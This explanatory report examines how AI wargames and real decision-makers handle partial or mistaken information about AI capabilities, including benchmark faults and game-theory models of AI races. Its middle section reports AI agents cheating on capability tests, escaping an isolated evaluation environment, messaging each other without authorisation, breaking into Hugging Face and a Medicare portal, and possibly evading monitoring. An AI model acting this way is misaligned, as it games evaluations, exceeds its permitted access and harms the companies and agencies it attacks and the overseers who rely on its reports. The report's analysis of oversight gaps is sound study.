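# Wargaming decisions made with partial or mistaken information about AI capabilities and risks

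## What a wargame is and what its players may not know

A wargame is an exercise in which people in assigned roles make decisions in a made-up conflict or crisis and face the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia. An officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions there in the 1820s for playing out troop manoeuvres, and called the game *Kriegsspiel*, German for "wargame". Other armies copied it. Businesses, emergency services, universities and aid organisations now run wargames too, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017).

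In the last few years, research institutes have begun running wargames about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies make decisions about AI without knowing exactly what their own systems can do, what a rival has built, how soon more capable systems will arrive or how dangerous they will be, and some of what they believe is false. It may take years to find out who was mistaken, but the organisers of a wargame know the ground truth, meaning the facts of the game world regardless of what players have heard. They can therefore check players' beliefs against it.

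Wargamers have no agreed definition of wargaming. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, compare several definitions and agree with an older remark that each tends to reflect whoever wrote it. Most share the three elements listed in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*: players make decisions, something makes those decisions hard, and the players must then respond to the results. The handbook calls the difficulty "friction", which can come from an opponent, a shortage of money or poor information.

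They also require the players to be human. If software makes the decisions, they class the event as computer analysis. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, three political scientists, likewise put "human players" first in their definition, which Tecott quotes in a review of their work. This requirement excludes some recent work called wargaming. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI models play out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional US-China crisis, and only the experts' part is a wargame in the strict sense. The strict sense is the useful one for studying what people do when they lack the facts.

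### From briefing to consequence

A wargame starts with a sponsor, usually a senior official who wants help with a problem. A designer turns the problem into a scenario and rules. On the day, a control team briefs the players, plays the roles nobody else holds and decides the outcome of each move. Facilitators keep the players on schedule, and analysts record what the players choose and why.

Each turn begins with a briefing on the situation, the players' goals, the means at their disposal and whatever intelligence their side would have. The players debate what to do and submit a move. Some games let them propose anything, while others offer a menu. In *Algorithmic Stability*, a pair of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington ran in early 2023, each player opened by picking three responses from a list of 24. The control team then works out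 the results of the moves, a step called adjudication, and reports them to the players, often with an inject, which is a piece of news or an event that the control team introduces. The next turn starts from the new situation, which may be minutes or years later in game time.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one turn of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI and geopolitics that twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers were playing in Paris. The team representing the United States decided to block all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories.

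Adjudication matters more in games about AI than in most others. An umpire can rule by fixed tables (rigid adjudication), professional judgement (free adjudication) or a mix of the two, and some games leave it to the players to agree on what would happen. Tables for an artillery duel can draw on firing data, but nobody has such data for an AI system that does not exist yet, so the umpire has to rule by judgement, and the players treat the ruling as a fact of the game world. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that controllers can become a "dominant player", above all in games whose main product is the players' decisions and beliefs.

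### Kinds of game

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss how they would respond to a scenario told in stages. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions*, using a US standards agency's wording, says that a facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions. RAND, an American research organisation, uses this format in its *Day After AGI* exercises. Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and recommend a response to a development in advanced AI. Often nobody plays the other side, so participants don't face a response to their recommendations. Such an exercise can show what officials would advise when they first learn of a development, but it is a weaker guide to how they would adapt after an opponent responded. DEWH, a British defence wargaming team, accordingly places the tabletop exercise between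 facilitated discussion and the full adversarial wargame.

A closed game has opposing teams, and each sees only its own information and moves. The classic arrangement uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, who pass to each team only what they judge it would have found out. Misunderstandings then arise without being scripted, as when one team sees part of the other's move and draws the wrong conclusion. Two runs of the same closed game are hard to compare because they diverge after the first few decisions, and it becomes hard to tell whether a later difference came from the information or from the quarrel that the players happened to get into.

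The 1.5-sided game loses some of that realism because players face an opponent whose moves the designers scripted in advance, though the players may not know this. In the CSIS games, players led a fictional Green State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over the security of a small ally. Purple escalated in every run, whatever Green did, so every group faced the same provocations and the researchers could compare their responses. But because no offer from Green could calm Purple down, a game of this kind cannot show whether a conciliatory move would have worked.

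NATO's wargamers call a game analytic if its purpose is to inform a sponsor rather than to train the players. In a stricter kind of analytic game, run like an experiment, researchers write two or more versions of the briefing, called treatments, that differ in one respect. They give each version to a different group and compare the groups' choices. CSIS randomly assigned its 29 players to two treatments whose packets were identical except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game about cyber weapons and nuclear crises, with 580 players, to explore three hypotheses. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions in its handbook that no two wargames are ever alike and that a wargame by itself seldom yields meaningful numbers. Treatments, random assignment and a scripted opponent can meet that objection, at least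 in part.

A single event can combine several of these designs. The CSIS games were tabletop exercises with a scripted opponent and two treatments.

### Ways of lacking the facts

Wargamers tend to use "the fog of war" or "imperfect information" for everything that players cannot see. Game theorists distinguish between kinds of ignorance, and the distinction is worth keeping because sensible players act differently depending on which kind they face.

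Incomplete information means not knowing a fact about the situation or another actor, such as how capable a rival's AI is. Imperfect information means not seeing the moves that others have made. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, bidders have incomplete information if they do not know what the painting is worth to the others, and imperfect information if they cannot see the others' bids. A player with a false belief believes something untrue, and usually does not feel that any information is missing. Under deep uncertainty, the people concerned know so little that they cannot agree on a probability.

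An invented case shows how the decisions can differ. A laboratory in Velia, a rival of Norland, has finished a new AI model. Norland's intelligence service reports to ministers that the model can break into defended computer networks without human help. If the model works, Velia will use it to attack Norland. The ministers have three options. They can do nothing, in which case the attack would cause $50 billion in damage. They can patch the most exposed networks for $4 billion, which would limit the damage to $20 billion. Or they can rebuild all the networks for $10 billion and suffer no damage. The table gives the expected cost of each option, which is the outlay plus the product of the damage and the chance that the model works.

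| Option | Chance of 5% | Chance of 40% | Chance of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2.5 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Patch | $5 billion | $12 billion | $16 billion |
| Rebuild | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Suppose first that the ministers have incomplete information and that everyone accepts a chance of 40%. Rebuilding, at $10 billion, is the cheapest option. Ministers who knew the truth in advance would spend that $10 billion in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, which averages $4 billion. It is therefore worth paying up to $6 billion for a source who can settle the matter before they choose.

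Under deep uncertainty, there is no longer an agreed 40% chance. One agency puts it at 5%, another at 60%, and neither accepts the other's method. Doing nothing looks best at the lower figure and rebuilding looks best at the higher one. A common rule for such cases is to choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice. Doing nothing could turn out $20 billion worse than the best choice, rebuilding $7.5 billion and patching $6 billion, so this rule selects the patch. A more cautious rule, which compares only the highest expected cost of each option, selects the rebuild. The figures don't show which rule is right, and ministers who disagree at this point may be disagreeing about how cautious to be rather than about Velia.

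Now suppose the ministers know for certain that the model works, but not whether Velia has already used it to plant hostile software in Norland's power grid. This is imperfect information. Stronger outer defences would come too late if the software is already there, so the ministers need to search the grid first. Until they have done so, they should avoid any threat that assumes the power will stay on.

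In the last version, Velia staged the demonstration that Norland's spies observed, and the model does not work. Ministers who are sure of the report rebuild at once and waste $10 billion. They will not pay for a second source because they think there is nothing left to learn. If they are instead sure of a false report that a working model is a fake, the mistake costs them $50 billion. No rule for choosing under uncertainty helps, because the ministers would be applying it to mistaken beliefs. A habit of checking that they adopted beforehand can help, such as running an independent test or having an analyst argue the other side.

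### What may be unknown about AI

Decision-makers may not know how reliable their own AI system is, what a rival's system can do, how fast the field is moving, or how dangerous the technology is.

Ignorance of one's own side's capabilities is an old problem. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a British general, J. M. Grierson, ran a five-month wargame of a war between France and Germany in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels, but in the game only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. Planners can count ships, but it is harder to establish whether an AI system that did well in trials will be reliable in a crisis unlike any of them. CSIS notes a worry among scholars that defence planners will rely on "brittle and black-boxed" recommendations, from systems that fail outside familiar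 conditions and whose workings nobody can inspect. A government may also know less about a system than the company that built it. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that governments in the simulated crisis depended on what the developer chose to share.

Players may know some facts about a rival's capability but not others. In the CSIS treatment with unknown capabilities, players knew that Purple had AI but did not understand how Purple had built it into its decision-making. A state can thus learn that a rival's AI system exists, and even how well it performs, without knowing how much the rival's generals let the system decide.

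A major uncertainty about the speed of AI progress is when anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Sources define AGI differently, and the differences affect play. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice in a run of *Day After AGI* exercises depended on how much time they thought was left to act. That estimate depended on how each of them defined AGI, so some of their apparent disagreement about the future was about what the term meant. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in power for whoever builds AGI first, wanted a more aggressive response that would have cut short the government's normal procedures.

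Danger covers several fears. RAND, in a mathematical model of the race to AGI, lists an AGI that its makers cannot control, amateurs who use AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that ends in war. The model compares these perceived risks with the perceived benefits of being first. Experts also disagree about when the danger peaks. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) compares the danger of the ambiguous period before AGI with that of the race itself. Beliefs can create part of the danger they are about. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider a race that states run because they expect the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. The race is hazardous even if that expectation is false.

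These unknowns differ in whether anyone knows the answer. Somebody in Velia knows a good deal about Velia's model, so a spy, an inspector or a defector could in principle reduce Norland's ignorance. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so spying cannot reveal the date. Ignorance about a rival therefore tends to be incomplete information, while ignorance about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be tends towards deep uncertainty. A control team can state a rival's capability as a fact of the scenario, but when it also fixes the date of AGI or the odds of losing control, it supplies an answer that no expert has.

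A player may also not know what the rival believes about the player's own side, which is second-order ignorance. If Velia's leaders see Norland rebuilding its networks, they may think it is preparing to strike first. If Norland rebuilds in secret, they may think the networks are still vulnerable and attack a target they would otherwise have left alone. Players in the CSIS games faced the same problem. They wanted to send more reconnaissance to watch Purple State, but worried that Purple's AI-assisted warning systems would be unable to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They recommended the reconnaissance anyway because they judged the information worth the risk. The designers had scripted Purple's moves, so no Purple team could misread the reconnaissance, and the games could not test whether the players' fear was justified. Testing that requires a closed game with people on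 both sides, each side holding a belief about the other that the control team can check.

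## How well governments and companies know what AI systems can do

Outside a wargame, there is no control team that knows what an AI system can really do. The company that builds a model has to find out by testing it, and the results can be misleading. The company's own government learns most of what it knows from the company. A rival state knows even less, because it sees only released products, published results and what its spies can obtain. In 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and the governments of Australia and the United States each lacked, for a time, facts they needed about what an AI system had done.

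### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually measure a model's capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers are marked automatically. A score shows only how well the model did on those tasks. Anyone who wants to know what the model could do for a criminal or an army has to infer it from the score, and any fault in the tasks or the marking carries over into the conclusion.

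SWE-bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, turned out to have many such faults. Each task gives the model a description of a past change to a real software project. The model writes code to make the change, and hidden tests check that code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in February because the older SWE-bench Verified had been spoiled by contamination, meaning that test material had appeared in models' training data, but the company withdrew the recommendation in July.

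OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as apparently faulty. AI agents examined those, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

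The faults distort scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct code fails. Others check so little that half-finished code passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed some of them, perhaps because the tests were lax or because it had been exposed to the answers before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

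A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. Excluding the tasks whose main fault was lax testing lowers OpenAI's two counts to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the other audit's range. OpenAI uses such scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules on what safeguards a dangerous model needs, so a bad benchmark can also lead the company to misjudge whether a model is safe to release.

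METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

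| Scoring of a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure |

The lowest figure is about a day and a half of skilled human work. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

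An invented example shows how the scoring rule can change the result so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its horizon is below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80% of the time and its horizon is well above 30 hours. Excluding the attempts where it cheated gives three successes in five, or 60%, but five attempts are too few to rely on. When METR excluded such attempts, it lost all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years.

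Which rule is right depends on the question. A firm that wants to give the model a programming job should count cheating as failure, because the job is still undone. Someone worried about break-ins should hesitate to do so, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skill as finding one in a company's network. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement had failed, it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which the developer, OpenAI, had supplied, and on the long-run trend in AI progress.

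A low score can be just as hard to interpret. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Before July 2026, 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. A model may fail one of these because it lacks the skill or because the task is impossible.

Forecasts of what future models will do are no more reliable. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports their view that specific forecasts had repeatedly been wrong and that many experts had kept shortening their timelines as AI improved, which means those experts had been underestimating the pace. Benchmark results suggest the same. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled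 in eight months. But leaked answers and lax tests may account for part of such a rise, so forecasters who expected a smaller one may have underestimated the models by less than the scores suggest.

### What a government or a rival can find out

Participants at the Capitol thought that most benchmarks measure the wrong things for policy. Officials want to know whether a system can automate research, work alone for long periods or shift a military balance, and a score on a law-school entrance test is a poor guide to any of these. Participants also thought the US government was not equipped for more general and autonomous systems. The Federation of American Scientists lists two remedies aimed directly at the government's knowledge of AI: staff who can test models themselves, and a regular channel for developers to report incidents and emerging risks.

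For now, governments depend on developers to learn what AI systems can do, chiefly because private firms build the models. An analysis in the American magazine *The National Interest*, as reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, attributes more than 90% of the leading models of 2025 to the private sector. A ministry can buy access to a product once it is on sale. Before that, and for models that are never sold, it can test only what the company agrees to hand over. Shamir and colleagues studied a simulated crisis in which governments were in the same position.

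An independent assessment, which players in some AI crisis exercises ask for, reduces this dependence but does not end it. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff then had to approve the report. METR writes that their review changed none of its conclusions and that it was free to publish anything based on public information. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the arrangement for formal oversight. A government reading the report therefore has to rely on METR's statement that nothing important is missing, because it cannot check.

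Rival states have to guess at each other's intentions as well as their capabilities. The Capitol participants described low trust between the United States and China, little sharing of information and uncertainty about how each uses AI. They warned against assuming that both countries are racing towards AGI. As far as they could tell from public sources, Chinese policy puts more weight on spreading existing AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries. So an American official could know what China's best model can do and still misjudge what Beijing wants from it.

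The *National Interest* analysis describes the "missile gap", the American fear that the Soviet Union had more missiles after it launched Sputnik 1 in 1957, when the United States was actually ahead. Missiles can be photographed, but a company can keep an AI model on its own computers without telling anyone. In July 2026 such a model led the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

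Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had been working through ExploitGym and were looking for its answers.

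OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, to see the most its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. That isolation had already failed by late May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet and saw one exchange unauthorised messages with others. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to the same kind of messages and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and testing resumed after a security team repaired it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the repair did not know about the agents' message board or understand what their communication meant. The people deciding in July whether to resume testing lacked relevant facts that the company had had since May.

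Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, but the company believed it might be one of the victims. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

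The mistake came to light after a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. At first nobody had reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and its investigators had also found the storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and more than seven weeks after the first signs inside OpenAI.

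Finding out what happened required records from both companies. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 events in the company's records, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained attack commands. The team finished the analysis on its own machines with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The incident also changed what OpenAI believed about capability. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol had become better at sustaining long cyber operations. The company wrote that the attack implied these "theoretical capabilities" applied in real-world settings. The tests had correctly indicated the models' growing skill but left open whether it would carry over to a working company's defences, which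 OpenAI discovered by accident.

That first account misleadingly described the second model involved, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, as a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI explained that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. An official who relied on the first description would have prepared for a product that was not coming, and might have missed that only a small number of OpenAI staff ever used the model that was most active in the attack.

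The agents were also working from wrong information. Most already had the correct answers to their tasks. Some had reasoned from the published description of ExploitGym that the marking would also check how they had reached an answer, and others picked up this belief from the messages. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days when this could not raise their scores.

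### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was gathering figures on Australian health spending for an internal evaluation. It got past the access controls of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patients' data, though a forensic investigation continues.

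Nobody knew about the Medicare episode for about eight weeks, until OpenAI found it in mid-August while going back through earlier training and evaluation runs. On 28 July, OpenAI had written that its review so far had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, only a small number of cases in which models had used exposed passwords on other public services. This was an honest account of an unfinished search, but a reader in Canberra could easily have taken it as reassurance.

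OpenAI then waited almost four more weeks, until 10 September, to send a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office heard over the weekend of 19 and 20 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September.

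Albanese blamed OpenAI for taking "way too long", and the company was responsible for most of the delay. But his office did not know until more than a week after the email arrived. Drawing on emails and texts from the time, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also finds delays in Canberra. Requiring developers to report faster would shorten only part of the delay.

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A government doesn't need a complete account to start checking its own servers, and Australia lost nearly a month in which it could have done so. Waiting does have some merit, because early accounts can be wrong, as the description of the "pre-release" model was.

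The case also weakens an argument METR made in June. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol. It reasoned that a company that catches such behaviour would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power. METR published this on 26 June, eight days after the agent had entered the Medicare portal, and OpenAI had not noticed the access by then. The two situations differ somewhat, because METR was praising OpenAI's monitoring of models in everyday internal use, and the Medicare access happened during an evaluation. Still, METR could consider only the misbehaviour that OpenAI had found. It did warn that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in reported incidents would then be hard for the company to interpret, and harder for a government that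 sees only the reports.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN first reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) is one of many articles that repeat the account.

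Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined secret and public material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and sent the report out. The commanders who received it had a false belief about the ship and seem not to have known that a chatbot was the source. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report looked like any other. The commanders therefore had little reason to apply any doubts they had about AI to it.

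Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found that the conclusion had come from AI and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and boarding a merchant ship might have caused only a diplomatic quarrel. The later accounts repeat CNN's without independent confirmation. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had not immediately responded to a request for comment. CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying. Its sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US military has no common rules for catching them.

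## What theory predicts about racing, hiding and revealing

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, includes models of rivals who must act without knowing how capable the other side is. These models are far simpler than any real race, but they specify which beliefs lead to which choices, and researchers can check those predictions in a wargame.

### Types, beliefs and strategies

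The standard method comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who set it out in papers published in 1967 and 1968. He treated an unknown fact as an unseen move. Before play begins, an imaginary player called Nature picks each player's type, meaning what only that player knows, such as how good its AI is. Each player sees its own type and has to guess the others'. This turns incomplete information into imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to analyse.

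A strategy in such a game specifies what a player will do for each type it might be. Velia, Norland's fictional rival, might plan to demonstrate its hacking model in public if the model works and stay silent if it does not. Norland cannot see whether the model works, but if it knows Velia's plan, it can infer this from what Velia does. The players are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when no type of any player expects to do better by acting differently, given its beliefs and the other players' plans.

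Players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose Norland starts with an estimate of 40% that Velia's model works. Its analysts think Velia would put on a convincing demonstration 90% of the time with a working model and 30% of the time with a fake. In 100 such cases, Velia would put on 36 genuine demonstrations and 18 fake ones, so after seeing one Norland should raise its estimate to 36 in 54, or two-thirds. If Velia stays silent, Norland should lower its estimate to 9%. If Velia were as likely to put on a convincing demonstration with a fake as with a working model, seeing one should leave Norland's estimate at 40%.

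Under Bayes' rule, no demonstration would move ministers who started at 0% or 100%. Most of these models also assume that everyone starts from the same odds and that those odds are correct, so they are better at describing people who lack facts than people who have the facts wrong.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

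Two numbers describe the setting. The first, µ, measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. The second, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, each team cares only about its own chance of building an AI that works. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety and each wins half the time. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to just under 55%, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster. Its chance of building a working AI would fall from 50% to 49%, so it has no reason to cut safety.

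In another version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that builds on the model, notes that this version has to be solved for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With these numbers, each team in equilibrium sets its safety at half its capability, so a rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with a capability of 1.5 could drop its safety to 0.5, score 1 and win for certain, with a 50% chance of a working AI. It could also stay completely safe, score 0.5 and win half the time, for the same 50% chance of success. At a safety of 0.75, it wins three times in four and succeeds in three-quarters of those wins, or 56% overall, and no other choice does better.

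Finally, suppose both capabilities are public, at 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for the laggard. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.75, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.45, which gives it about a 45% chance of success instead of none. To make overtaking not worthwhile, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the laggard could draw level only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

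| What the teams know | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.8 and 0.4 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 10% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Public knowledge reduces the danger when the gap between teams is wide, because the laggard sees that it cannot win and the leader sees that it can be careful without losing its lead. When the gap is narrow, public knowledge increases the danger. The second effect is larger in this setting, so on average the danger rises with each fact the teams learn.

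Armstrong and colleagues found that private knowledge of capabilities can also be riskier than public knowledge. If both numbers are halved, to µ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give an average risk of 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. Skill then matters so little that a team that cannot see its rival always takes large risks. A laggard that can see the leader often stays out of the race, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. With µ = 4 and e = 1, private knowledge is much safer, with an average risk of 8% against 23% for public knowledge. A secret race is then dangerous only if both teams are weak, while an open race is dangerous whenever their capabilities are close, which is more likely.

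In this model, complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but that result depends heavily on the kind of ignorance. The teams don't know their capabilities, but they know µ and the odds. Armstrong and colleagues argued that this case was close to AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under deep uncertainty, however, a team that assumed the worst about its rival might cut corners on safety where the model predicts it wouldn't.

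### When luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for two states racing for a military technology. In their model, a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. A state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time at m = 2 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

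This changes the advice about openness. In the plotted case, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer below m = 6 and private knowledge is safer above it. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Public knowledge therefore raises the risk when small leads settle the race, the rivals regard losing as nearly as bad as a disaster, and capabilities vary enough for skill to matter. When luck plays a large part, public knowledge lowers the risk, because two well-matched rivals gain little by undercutting each other and soon stop, while a weak state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities keeps taking risks.

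In this model too, learning one's own capability never makes the race safer. Risk also rises when the loser can cause a disaster as well, for instance because both states run dangerous tests. This is because each state then suffers from the other's carelessness and benefits less from its own care. That variant is probably closer to AI, where several companies test powerful systems at once.

The players may be wrong about how decisive a race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States went on to the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite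 the atmosphere. Both states know m in the model, but real states have only opinions about it. A state that wrongly believes a small lead will be decisive has the same reason to cut corners as one that is right.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is far behind would give up in *Racing to the Precipice*, but in this model it may gamble on the risky technology if it is a bitter enemy. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

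### The choice to accelerate

In the race models, the players are already competing and choose how carefully to do so. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, asked when two countries would choose to race at all. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One will build AGI first and receive a payoff A, and the other will receive B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of building AGI first.

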